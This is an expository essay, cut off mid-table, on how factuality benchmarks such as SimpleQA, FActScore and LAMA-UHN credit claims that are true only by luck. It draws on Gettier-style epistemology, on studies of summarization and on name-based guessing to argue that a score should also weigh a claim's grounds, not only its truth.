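# Scoring factuality when a language model's claims are true only by accident

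## What factuality benchmarks measure, and how a claim can be right by accident

A factuality benchmark tests how often a language model's statements are true. Researchers give the model a fixed set of questions or writing tasks, compare its output with a reference source such as Wikipedia, and report the result as a score. In most benchmarks, that score depends only on whether the statements are true. But a model can make a true statement without having learned the fact, as a student can guess the right answer on an exam, and these benchmarks give it the same credit as if it had learned the fact.

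In an invented example, someone asks a model where Karin Ekdahl, a little-known textile designer, was born, and the model correctly answers "Sweden". The model may have learned her birthplace from an obituary in its training text, or it may have had no text about her and based the answer on her Swedish-looking name. The response is the same either way, so even a grader who knows the correct answer can't tell from it which happened.

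The case adapts one from Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, whose example was the novelist Astrid Lindgren. Earlier researchers had studied how GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, retrieves facts. They used 1,209 prompts that the model completed correctly, and assumed that it had recalled the fact each time. Saynova and colleagues judged that 510 of the answers probably rested on surface cues, such as the look of a person's name. In a separate count, they judged 365 answers unlikely to have come from memory, because few people look up their subjects on Wikipedia. The two counts may overlap, and the filters for surface cues can only show that a cue was available. GPT-2 XL is also very weak by current standards, so we can infer little about present systems from these proportions. But anyone who reads a factuality score as a measure of knowledge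 still makes the same mistaken assumption.

### Where the words come from

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one, usually from among the more probable. The probabilities come mainly from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out, nobody has labelled the statements in that text as true or false. Later training aims partly to reduce errors.

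Given the words "Karin Ekdahl was born in", the model may assign "Sweden" a high probability because an obituary paired her name with the country, or because thousands of texts about other people paired similar names with it. The model outputs only the probability, with no record of which training texts raised it.

How often a guess from a name succeeds depends on the kind of fact. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes regularities such as spelling, which a model can learn from patterns, from arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which it cannot work out if they are missing from the training text. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while a guess at Ekdahl's country of birth from the name might well be right most of the time. We would therefore expect accidentally true claims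 to be more common where a cue narrows the possible answers.

### Short questions and long outputs

The simplest benchmarks consist of short questions with one answer each. The best documented is SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. It has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Human annotators wrote each question to have a single answer that would not change over time, and they linked to a web page supporting that answer. They could keep a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models got it wrong, so the set is hard by design. A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first one's answer. The question stayed in the set only if the two agreed and their sources came from at least two different websites.

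As a last check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions. After setting aside grading mistakes and the annotator's own errors, Wei and colleagues found defects in 2.8% of these questions and estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, and for others reputable sources disagreed. For example, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

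A language model does the grading. It receives the question, the reference answer and the response, and it returns one of three grades:

- *Correct*: the response contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- *Incorrect*: the response contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges.
- *Not attempted*: the response neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it.

The "not attempted" grade covers responses that decline to answer or state that the model does not know. The grader receives no information about how the model arrived at its answer. Under the grading instructions, "Hedging and guessing are permissible", provided the response includes the right answer and no wrong information. One sample response that earns full credit names Barack Obama's daughters correctly but adds that the speaker isn't sure and would have to double-check.

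Wei and colleagues describe the ideal model for SimpleQA as one that answers as many questions correctly as it can and does not attempt those on which it is not confident. They did not intend the benchmark to reward guessing, and they published the proportions of questions that each model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and did not attempt. GPT-4o got 38.2% correct and 60.8% incorrect and left 1% unattempted, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% correct and 36.1% incorrect and left 35% unattempted. Kalai and colleagues note that accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, is nevertheless often used as SimpleQA's headline number. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reuses SimpleQA's grading scheme with small changes, and its primary metric is also accuracy, with the abstention rate secondary. Under the judging instructions for *NaijaFacts* (2026), a benchmark of facts about Nigeria,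 a refusal counts as incorrect.

Models have many chances to guess on these tests. Kalai and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA at default settings and measured accuracies from 37% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 71% (Gemini 3 Pro), so even the best model had no correct answer for more than a quarter of the questions.

A request for a biography of Karin Ekdahl, unlike a question about her birthplace, has no single reference answer. Benchmarks for long outputs, such as FActScore, therefore split the text into claims and check each one against a reference source. A *claim* is one checkable statement in a model's output (some papers call it an atomic fact). The sentence "Ekdahl, born in Sweden in 1921, designed rugs" contains three: her country of birth, her year of birth and her work. *Factual precision* is the share of claims that the reference source supports. If an encyclopedia article on Ekdahl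 confirms the country and the rugs but gives another year, the sentence's precision is two thirds. The score is the same even if the model guessed the country from her name.

### Truth and grounds

*Factuality* is whether a claim is true of the world, judged in practice against a reference source. *Grounds* are whatever connects a model's claim to the fact that makes it true, such as training text or a document the user supplied. A false claim has no such fact, but it can have grounds in a looser sense if the model took it from a usually reliable kind of source that was wrong in this case. A claim can be true or false, with or without grounds, which gives four cases.

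| | With grounds | Without grounds |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | An obituary in the training text gives Ekdahl's birthplace as Sweden. The model learned this, and the obituary is right. | The model learned nothing about Ekdahl and inferred Sweden from her name. She was in fact born there. |
| **False** | A reference book in the training text wrongly gives her birthplace as Norway, and the model repeats it. | The model inferred Sweden from her name, but she was born in Finland, to a Swedish-speaking family. |

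A claim in the upper right cell is an *accidentally true claim*. A Swedish name is some evidence that Ekdahl was born in Sweden, and philosophers have long disagreed about what separates knowledge from true belief. The claim belongs in the right-hand column because the name would have led the model to "Sweden" even if Ekdahl had been born in Finland. A claim can fall in the lower left cell because the benchmark's own reference is the faulty source. A model that learned Nixon's retirement date from the website that SimpleQA's annotators did not follow would be marked wrong despite having good grounds.

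The word *hallucination* has had several meanings, which *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces. Researchers in machine translation first used it for translations that had nothing to do with the source text. In summarization it came to cover anything the source document did not support, including true statements. As models began to answer questions without a source document, many writers began using it for false statements, and OpenAI now defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". The lucky answer about Ekdahl is a hallucination in the summarizers' sense but not in OpenAI's. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms, notes that some authors use the term "factual hallucination" for correct content that a reader could not infer from the source. Plausible falsehood is the more common meaning today, but a reported hallucination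 rate is hard to interpret without knowing which meaning the paper uses.

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training models to be more factual, uses a similar table. It crosses a model's knowledge with its behavior, and one of the six categories is "Unknown but answered correctly". Cases in that category are hard to identify. The method samples six answers to each question and treats the model as having the knowledge if at least one matches the reference, so a single lucky sample can make an unknown fact count as known.

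In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) avoided this difficulty by controlling what the model could see. In each task, the model saw a table of five candidates, with one decisive field marked as not supplied, and had to say which candidate qualified. The instructions explained that missing meant unknown, and the model could look up the field with a single tool call. Every visible table had two hidden completions, one that made the model's answer right and one that made it wrong, so a model that answered without looking up the field had no grounds for its answer, even if the answer was right. In 64 of these tasks, a fixed setup of Qwen3-32B gave 21 unsupported answers, of which 11 were right by accident and 10 were wrong.

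The near-even split follows from the paired design, so it doesn't estimate how often claims are true by accident in ordinary use. The tasks were also small and artificial, and one setup of another model, Gemma 4, made no unsupported claims in a separate run of 512 responses. Still, the experiment produced real outputs for both right-hand cells and shows that the visible evidence behind them can be identical.

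Evidence from ordinary prose is less clear. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Wikipedia articles both normally and with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what a model can learn from any one passage. Human raters then judged whether the claims in generated articles were true and whether the original article supported them. Among the articles with the better automatic scores, the normally trained model averaged 0.51 for truth and 0.54 for support, while the privately trained model averaged 0.43 for truth and 0.32 for support. The privately trained model's gap is roughly what one would expect if some of its claims were true without coming from the article. But those claims may have had grounds in the large amount of other text the model was trained on.

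### What luck does to a score

The case for worrying about accidentally true claims rests on three claims of its own, each of which needs testing.

Lucky guesses make the score overstate the model's knowledge. Suppose a model has learned a share *k* of the answers and gets all of those right, then guesses the rest and is right with probability *g*. Its expected accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*. With 1,000 questions, *k* = 0.3 and *g* = 0.25, it gets 300 answers right from knowledge and about 175 by luck, for a score of 47.5%. If the questions are all about birthdays, *g* falls to 1/365 and luck adds only about two correct answers, so the overstatement depends heavily on the questions. It was considerable in Bronder's experiment, where the model was correct in 54 of the 64 tasks (84%) but had support for its answer in only 43 (67%).

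An inflated score can also be a poor guide to performance on new questions, if the cues behind the model's lucky guesses no longer work there. Suppose the model above is tested on people whose names mislead, such as Swedish-speaking Finns and the grandchildren of emigrants to Minnesota, and its hit rate on guesses drops from 0.25 to 0.05. If it can still answer 30% of the questions from learned facts, its score falls from 47.5% to 33.5%. A model that had earned the same 47.5% entirely from learned facts, and knew as large a share of the new answers, would still score 47.5%. Where the same cues keep working, the inflated score still predicts performance well. How far everyday use differs from a benchmark's questions has to be measured case by case.

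The last claim is that developers who select models by accuracy will end up with models that guess. OpenAI illustrates this with two of its own models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. When the newer model did answer, it was right about 46% of the time, against 24% for o4-mini, but o4-mini has the higher accuracy over all questions. Deducting a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order. Kalai and colleagues argue that such rankings affect later models, because developers use scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms.

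The ranking is simple arithmetic, but the feedback from scoring to guessing is harder to establish, because these two models belong to different generations and differ in much more than how often they guess. A cleaner test would train the same model under two scoring rules and compare how often each version answers questions whose answers it never learned.

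## What counts as having grounds, and whether a score should depend on them

In the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers held that a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they have good reason to believe it. In his 1963 paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Edmund Gettier described two cases in which someone meets all three conditions but doesn't seem to know, because their belief is true only by luck.

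In one of Gettier's cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith then gets the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. He had good reason to believe his conclusion, but his reasons were all about Jones, and the conclusion was true because of the coins in Smith's pocket.

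The argument works only if people can have good reason to believe something false, as Smith did about Jones, and if they then also have good reason to believe whatever they deduce from it. Most philosophers accepted Gettier's verdict, and much of the later work on knowledge has been an attempt to find a condition that rules out Smith's kind of luck.

A language model can be in Smith's position. Suppose an encyclopedia in its training text confuses Karin Ekdahl, the invented textile designer, with a cousin of the same name, and gives the cousin's birthplace, which is Sweden. The designer was born in Sweden too. The model learned its answer from a usually reliable text that states it outright, but the text is based on where the cousin was born. So finding a passage in the training text that states a claim doesn't settle whether the model had grounds for it.

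### Conditions that exclude luck

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) turns five philosophical definitions of knowledge into requirements for language models. One comes from Crispin Sartwell, who held that knowledge is just true belief but set a high bar for belief. On this version, a model believes a claim if it gives the claim high confidence compared with the alternatives, and believes everything that follows from the claim and nothing that contradicts it. Sartwell thought that a lucky guess isn't knowledge because a guess isn't a belief. But if Ekdahl's name makes "Sweden" far more probable than "Norway" or "Finland", and the model's other answers about her are consistent with that, the name-based answer counts as knowledge. Fierro and colleagues found that most research on what models know relies loosely on this definition or a similar one, usually without the consistency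 check. Typically, a model counts as knowing a fact if it completes one sentence correctly.

Their version of justified true belief drops the requirements about the model's other beliefs, but the answer must be at least partly explicable. Researchers could explain it by tracing it to training data that states it unambiguously or by showing how it follows from established facts. No such training data exists for the name-based answer. The answer would have to follow from the fact that most people with Swedish names were born in Sweden, which supports "probably Sweden" but not an unqualified "Sweden". Someone who allows fallible reasons, as Gettier did, might still call the answer justified.

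Fierro and colleagues attribute justified true belief to Robert Nozick, but in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) Nozick replaced justification with *tracking*. On his account, a person with a true belief has knowledge only if they would not have held the belief if it were false, and would still have held it if circumstances were slightly different but it were still true. He assumed in both cases that the person would form the belief by the same method. Smith fails the first condition, because he would have held his belief about the ten coins even if he himself had been carrying nine.

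The name-based answer fails too, and the earlier table lists it among the claims without grounds, because the name would have led the model to "Sweden" even if Ekdahl had been born in Finland. A model that had learned from an accurate obituary would then have answered "Finland". But Nozick asked for more than this connection between answer and fact. A model that learned Ekdahl's birthplace from the obituary but answers "Norway" when the user rewords the question doesn't track the truth. Fierro and colleagues cite research showing that models do give inconsistent answers to reworded prompts.

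If knowing a fact means tracking it, someone could know a fact without being able to know its obvious consequences. For example, if Ekdahl was born in Sweden, then her obituary is not mistaken in saying so. A model that learned from the obituary could track her birthplace, but it wouldn't track the fact that the obituary is not mistaken, because it would have repeated a mistaken obituary just as readily. Nozick accepted results like this, but many other philosophers found them hard to believe.

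Duncan Pritchard's *safety* condition, in *Epistemic Luck* (2005), requires instead that the person could not easily have been wrong. The belief must be true in nearly all similar situations where they form it in the same way. Whether the answer about Ekdahl is safe then depends on which situations count as similar. If her parents were settled in Gothenburg and had no plans to leave, she could hardly have been born anywhere else, and even the name-based answer counts as safe. That seems too generous, since the model had no information about her parents' plans. Pritchard and others later widened the condition to include other beliefs formed in the same way, which for a model would mean its answers about other people with Swedish names. Few philosophers would call the method safe if 10 in 100 of those answers were wrong, but many would if only 1 in 10,000 were.

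In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), Ernest Sosa compared a belief to an archer's shot. A shot can be accurate and skillful without being accurate *because* it was skillful, for example if one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa called a success that comes from skill *apt*, and held that knowledge is apt belief. Whether the answer about Ekdahl is apt depends on which skill is being assessed. It may well show skill at inferring origins from names, but it shows none at remembering facts about Ekdahl.

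Fierro and colleagues use a related definition from Linda Zagzebski, under which a model knows a true claim if it believes the claim only because it aims at truth. They concede that nobody has settled how to test this. One possible test they suggest is to look inside the model for separate mechanisms of recall and guessing, which would presumably exclude the name-based answer from knowledge.

In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson rejected the search for extra conditions, arguing that nobody can break knowledge down into belief plus other ingredients and that we should instead explain belief and justification in terms of knowledge. His view gives a tester little to measure. In the version by Fierro and colleagues, a model knows whatever its "knowledge bank" contains. If the bank is everything the model outputs, the model knows that Ekdahl was born in Sweden, but it also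 knows every falsehood it outputs. Williamson would not have accepted that, since on his view nobody can know something false. If the bank is a separate component that stores facts, the name-based answer doesn't count as knowledge because the bank has no entry for Ekdahl. However, Fierro and colleagues knew of no research that had found such a component in a model.

Their remaining definition, taken from J. L. Austin, treats knowledge as belief that leads to correct predictions about related matters. They compared several of the definitions on one fact, that platypuses are mammals, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model. It answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and mammals don't. Because of this contradiction, it did not meet the strict true-belief definition. It met the predictive definition because "mammals don't lay eggs" is right for nearly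 all mammals, and it passed the justification test because it gave a correct step-by-step explanation. The comparison covered one fact and a handful of questions, so it only illustrates that the definitions can disagree about the same answers.

Experts don't agree on a definition either. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Among the philosophers, 49% disagreed with the true-belief definition, while 52% of the computer scientists agreed with it. Zagzebski's definition was the most popular among the philosophers, with 62% agreeing, and 57% of the computer scientists also agreed with it. The version of Williamson's view was the least popular. 84% of the philosophers disagreed with it, though some may have been rejecting the paraphrase rather than the view itself. Only 11% of the philosophers and 34% of the computer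 scientists said that language models know things now. The survey did not cover tracking or safety, which come closest to describing what goes wrong with Ekdahl's birthplace.

### True additions to summaries

Researchers on automatic summarization faced a practical version of this problem before chatbots became common. A summarizer works from a source document, so a checker can see whether the document supports each statement in the summary. The researchers disagreed about how to treat statements that are true but unsupported by the document.

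In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) argued for accepting true details that are missing from the source if they improve the summary. In one example, a news article about the London mayoral election never mentions the year, but a model's summary and the journalist's own both correctly added "2016". People who summarize for a particular audience routinely add background, and Maynez and colleagues saw no reason to forbid models from doing so, though they noted that the field had reached no consensus.

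They then measured how often such additions were true. Human annotators compared one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles. For the best of the four systems, 73.1% of the summaries contained something that the article didn't support. Only about one in nine of those, or 7.8% of all the system's summaries, were true anyway. The count was strict, since all three annotators had to judge the whole summary true. Even so, accepting true additions would have made few of these summaries acceptable.

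The journalists' sentences were no better supported. Unsupported material appeared in 76.9% of them, mostly because the BBC had published them as introductions to the articles rather than summaries. A scoring rule that required support from the article would have penalized most of the human writing that the models were trained to imitate.

In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) also defended true additions, which they called *factual hallucinations*, against earlier researchers who had tried to reduce all unsupported material. In their example, the article refers only to "Mr Juncker", and the summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker".

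They labeled 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 summaries by a newer model, BART:

| Label | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.69% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.54% |
| Unsupported and not shown to be true | 421 | 14.83% |
| Distorted from something in the article | 55 | 1.94% |

Just over half of the additions from outside the article were true, a much higher share than Maynez and colleagues found. But the two studies used different models and counted different things. A summary with one true addition and one false one counts as false if annotators judge it as a whole, but as one of each if they judge the additions separately.

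To separate true additions from false ones automatically, Cao and colleagues computed two probabilities for each item *e*. The prior, P(*e* | *c*), comes from a model given only *c*, the rest of the summary. The posterior, P(*e* | *c*, *S*), comes from a model also given the source document *S*. False additions tended to have low values for both, while supported items and true additions tended to have high posteriors. The detector uses the two probabilities and whether the item appears in the document to find the 20 most similar examples, then classifies the item by their labels.

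The detector classified items as true or false with 90.95% accuracy, compared with 81.25% for a method that called an item false whenever it was missing from the article. It was less reliable at identifying items that were true but missing from the article, and about 39% of those it put in that category belonged elsewhere. The detector also depends on the models' probabilities, so it cannot distinguish a confident guess from a remembered fact.

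Cao and colleagues also looked for where the true additions came from. They trained a second model on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail instead of the BBC, and found that many of the true additions had a high posterior under the BBC-trained model and a low one under the second model. For the items with the largest difference, they retrieved the ten most similar training articles from each collection. The items appeared an average of 2.19 times in the BBC articles and 0.77 times in the others. They concluded that the model had learned many of these facts from the BBC training data.

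If so, many of the true additions had grounds outside the article and were not true by accident. But the evidence doesn't quite establish that. Another true addition was the location "Cardiff". If similar training articles often mention Cardiff, the model may have learned where this event happened, or only that events like it often happen there, and counting the mentions doesn't show which.

### Truth and support as separate scores

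*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, aims to stop researchers from using one word for two problems. It reserves "factuality" for the truth of an output and uses "hallucination" for an output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input.

In one of their examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By December 2024 this is false, because Paris has since hosted the Games, but it agrees with the training data and so is not a hallucination. In another example, the user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where the document says they took place. The model answers "Paris", which is true of the world but contradicts the document, so it is a hallucination.

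That case is more a failure to follow instructions than a lucky guess. The Ekdahl answer is closer to what Bang and colleagues call an *extrinsic* hallucination, one inconsistent with the training data. "Sweden" isn't inconsistent with training data that never mentions her. But they also count made-up details about a nonexistent bookstore in Hong Kong, so lack of support seems to be enough. An answer guessed from her name would then be a hallucination that happens to be true.

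In practice, though, Bang and colleagues' test of short answers would not catch a lucky guess, because a correct guess counts as a correct answer, as it would on SimpleQA. The test generates 5,000 questions from Wikipedia pages, which they assume were in most advanced models' training data. This should make lucky guesses rarer, but the test doesn't check whether the model learned the particular fact. A grading model marks each attempted answer correct, incorrect or unverifiable, and the last two count as hallucinations. GPT-4o declined 4.13% of the questions and hallucinated in 45.15% of the answers it gave.

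Another of their tests does exclude luck. It asks about invented animals, medicines, businesses and products, so no answer that describes them can be true by accident. Of two models from 2024, GPT-4o treated the invented thing as real in 42.31% of cases and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct in 6.88%. The Llama model also declined 56.77% of the answerable Wikipedia questions, so its low rate may partly reflect a general tendency to decline.

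### Should an accidentally true claim earn credit?

The simplest argument for scoring truth alone is that readers want true statements. Someone who asks where Ekdahl was born and gets the right answer has what they asked for, however the model arrived at it. A wrong answer would have misled them even if the model had taken it from a reputable encyclopedia.

How a model got its answers matters when people use a benchmark to estimate how it will do on questions nobody has checked, though it doesn't matter for judging a single answer. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) compares a calibrated laboratory test that yields the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" with a text-only model that produces the same sentence because such numbers are typical of lab reports. The sentence may be true both times, but only the laboratory's result would have changed if the amount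 of lead had been different. Reynolds makes the same point about a citation that a model generates from the usual pattern of citations. The paper proposes ways to test this account but doesn't report any results.

Defenders of truth scoring can reply that the solution is to test the model on more questions. If a heuristic stops working on new questions, the model's score on them will fall, and evaluators can notice this without a theory of grounds. This reply works if the new questions resemble the ones people will ask. A test made up of well-documented Swedes, for example, would not show how the model does on Swedish-speaking Finns. Defenders can also argue that luck averages out over a large test, but whether it does depends on the scoring rule.

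Some experimental evidence suggests that a model can succeed for reasons other than the ones it gives. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had a language model tune a compiler, the software that turns code into a runnable program. The model proposed changes to make programs run faster and explained why each should work. The changes succeeded 72% of the time, but the explanations matched the measurements only 41% of the time. If both figures cover the same attempts, at least 31% of the attempts succeeded with an explanation that the measurements didn't support. In one case, the model predicted that a change would help by reducing failed lookups in the processor's fast memory. The program ran at most 1.3% faster, and the rate of failed lookups barely changed.

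Chacón Sartori calls this epistemic luck. But he also suggests that the changes worked because the model had absorbed sound rules of thumb about compilers. If so, the successes may well carry over to similar programs. In a second task, choosing settings for training neural networks, the pattern reversed: 90% of the explanations matched but only 60% of the changes succeeded. With two tasks and an error of perhaps 10 to 15 points on the explanation scores, he claims only to show that success and correct explanation don't always occur together. The experiments also measured actions, so they provide little evidence about how often factual claims are true by accident.

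A more practical objection to scoring grounds is that they are harder to observe than a fact such as a birthplace. Training sets are enormous and often private, and Fierro and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't agreed on how to establish what justifies a model's output. Bang and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that the truth can be disputed and can change over time, whereas the training data is at least a fixed standard. But they couldn't inspect the training data of the models they tested, so they used Wikipedia instead, and a factuality benchmark could have used the same pages. For now the objection is serious for claims that a model makes from memory, but much weaker when the tester controls what the model sees, as Bronder did with the missing table fields.

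Defenders of truth scoring also point out that inference is useful. Juncker's title helps the reader, and a historian who knew nothing about Ekdahl except her name might also guess Sweden. A rule that penalized every step beyond the source would discourage such inferences. The best reply is that the historian would say it was a guess. Her name gives grounds for saying "Probably Sweden, judging by her name", but not for a flat "Sweden". A score that required grounds could give the hedged answer full credit and deny it only to the flat assertion. SimpleQA's grader would mark both answers correct, so the model gains nothing on that test by being open about the guess.

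Grounds matter because people usually take a flat assertion to mean that the speaker knows. Williamson argued that a person should assert only what they know. *The Polite Liar* (2025) applies a similar standard to language models without assuming that they have beliefs. If a model with no access to tracking data writes that a package will arrive on Tuesday, the assertion is unjustified even if the package does arrive on Tuesday. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that fluent, finished answers make readers feel that they know something without having judged it. Both papers make philosophical arguments, and experiments with readers would be needed to show how strongly people infer knowledge from a model's wording.

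An evaluation could score confidence instead of grounds. If a model is right in 90% of the cases where it expresses 90% confidence, readers know how far to trust it, wherever the confidence comes from. That may be enough for someone who has only the single answer. It is less helpful to someone who wants to check the answer, because the confidence doesn't show whether the model relied on something they can look up, such as an obituary, or on a hunch about a name.

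The problem gets worse when another program uses a model's output. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, consider systems in which a language model calls tools, some of them language models themselves, and treats whatever they return as observations. In their example, a risk-assessment tool queries a second model about a task, gets the answer "High risk", and the software files that answer alongside results from databases and sensors. The claim now looks like evidence, although nobody has observed anything. In Ekdahl's case, the second model could infer Sweden from her name and the first could report it as the result of a lookup, removing any hint of uncertainty in the original wording. Romanchuk and Bondar compare this to Gettier's cases, except that the software's design produces the mistake repeatedly. They recommend labeling each tool by whether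 it observes the world, computes from existing observations or generates new claims, and never counting generated claims as observations.

The paper's main result is a theorem: if a system treats all tool outputs alike and lets generated claims affect how much it trusts other claims, circular justification is unavoidable. This follows almost directly from the assumptions. The paper includes no experiments, so it doesn't estimate how many systems work this way or how many false or accidentally true claims get through. The argument also treats a second model's answer as adding no support, which is too strong. If that model learned Ekdahl's birthplace from her obituary, its answer is secondhand evidence, much like the word of someone who has read it. The difficulty is that the first model receives the same reply, "Sweden", whether the second model got it from the obituary or inferred it from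 Ekdahl's name.

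## How models reach true claims without knowing them

A model that has never learned a fact can still state it correctly in at least three ways. It can pick at random from the plausible answers, give an answer that is common for questions of that kind, or infer the answer from a cue such as a name.

### The odds of guessing right

The success rate of a random guess depends only on the number of possible answers. The chance of guessing a birthday is 1 in 365, but it rises to 1 in 12 if the question asks only for the month.

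Most facts are less evenly spread than birthdays, so a model that has learned the general frequencies can use them to guess. Suppose that 60% of the designers in a test are Swedish, 30% are Danish and 10% are Finnish. A model that always answers "Sweden" gets 60% right. A model that varies its answers in proportion to the frequencies gets 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46% right, which is better than the 33% it would get by choosing evenly among the three countries.

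The wording of a prompt alone can trigger this kind of guess. Saynova and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "London" often follows that phrase in the training text, whoever the sentence is about. They also invented a person named Balo Windhair and prompted GPT-2 XL with "Balo Windhair has a citizenship of". It predicted "Canada".

Common answers are often wrong. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge* (2025) includes a question about which instrument the jazz singer Svante Thuresson played before he focused on singing. The small model Gemma-4B answered "saxophone", a natural guess for a jazz musician, but Thuresson played the drums.

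Names narrow the possibilities much further. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026) tested how well GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, could predict nationality from a name, using 7,534 names and 99 possible nationalities. The model listed famous people with the same or a similar name, and the most common nationality on the list became the prediction. If it listed no one, it guessed the nationality directly. This method found the right nationality for 81.7% of the names, the right region out of 14 for 85.7%, and the right continent out of six for 91.3%. Always answering "Europe" would have been right roughly a third of the time, since 32 of the 99 nationalities were European.

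These figures probably overstate what a name alone reveals, because the names belong to real people and the model may have memorized facts about some of them. For example, for Carina Damm, who is Brazilian, the model predicted "German" when it reasoned directly from the name but "Brazilian" when it listed famous people. The second answer is hard to explain unless Damm herself appeared in its training data.

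Inoshita also tested three conventional classifiers trained on about 60,000 other names, which had to rely mainly on spelling. They predicted the correct nationality for 45–48% of the names and the correct continent for 77–78%. These figures may understate what a name reveals, since a language model has seen far more names. A reasonable estimate is that a name alone reveals the continent 77–91% of the time. The range for nationality is much wider, and some of the nationality errors were trivial, such as predicting "British" for someone labeled "English".

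### A knowledge test without the helpful names

Researchers noticed this problem before ChatGPT's release in 2022. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues released LAMA, a test of factual knowledge made of sentences with a missing word, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is ___." They reported that BERT, a Google model trained to fill in such blanks, did about as well as a database of facts that software had extracted from text. They speculated that models like BERT might one day replace such databases.

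Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, suspected that BERT was often guessing from names. For the native languages of four French-speaking actors, BERT gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. It correctly gave French only for Jean Marais, who has the most typically French first name of the four.

To measure the effect, they deleted questions in two steps. They first removed those whose answer appeared inside the subject's name, such as who produces the Fiat Multipla. This removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. Then they looked for personal names that hinted at the answer. For Jean Marais, they asked BERT in which language "Jean" is a common name, then asked the same about "Marais". If the correct answer to the original question was among BERT's top three responses for either name, they deleted the question.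 They applied this second filter to questions about people's languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death, and it removed more than half of those about nationality and native language. They called the remaining test LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

The table shows the percentage of questions for which each model's top answer was correct, averaged over the different kinds of question.

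| Questions | BERT, base size | BERT, large size | E-BERT-replace, base size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of LAMA | 29.2 | 30.6 | 29.1 |
| Without answers inside the subject's name | 22.3 | 24.6 | 29.2 |
| Also without revealing personal names (LAMA-UHN) | 20.2 | 23.0 | 28.2 |

BERT's score fell by 9.0 points at the smaller size and 7.6 at the larger. The last column helps to rule out the possibility that the deleted questions were simply easier, perhaps because they concerned better-known subjects. It shows E-BERT-replace, which is the same BERT model except that it receives a numerical representation of the subject, learned from Wikipedia, in place of the name. This version couldn't use the spelling, and its score fell by less than one point, so the deleted questions were easier mainly for a model that could see the names.

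Most of the drop in BERT's score came from the first filter, which removed questions whose answers the model could copy from the question. The second filter, which targeted personal names, lowered the average by only about two points. That average covers every kind of question, and the second filter affected only a few kinds, so the drop on those was larger. The drop in score doesn't show what share of BERT's correct answers were lucky, because the filters removed questions where the name suggested the correct answer, including any that BERT would have answered correctly without the hint.

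### Sorting recall from guesswork

LAMA-UHN removes suspicious questions but doesn't show how a model reached any particular answer. Saynova and colleagues tried to get closer to this with PRISM, a method for collecting examples of different routes to an answer. They applied three criteria to each prompt and the model's prediction:

1. *Fact completion*: the prediction has to be the right type of thing, such as a place after "was born in". A word like "the" doesn't qualify.
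2. *Confidence*: the prediction has to be among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the prompt. If it appears for only one wording, it counts as a guess.
3. *No heuristics*: the model should have had no obvious shortcut to the prediction. They checked for words shared between subject and answer, for revealing names, and for prompts that produce the same answer when "he" or "she" replaces the subject. They also used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model was likely to have memorized the fact.

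With these criteria they built a separate collection for each of four scenarios. The examples below come from GPT-2 XL.

| Scenario | Material | Prompt | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences that continue with an ordinary word | "Nara also enjoyed success in" | "the" |
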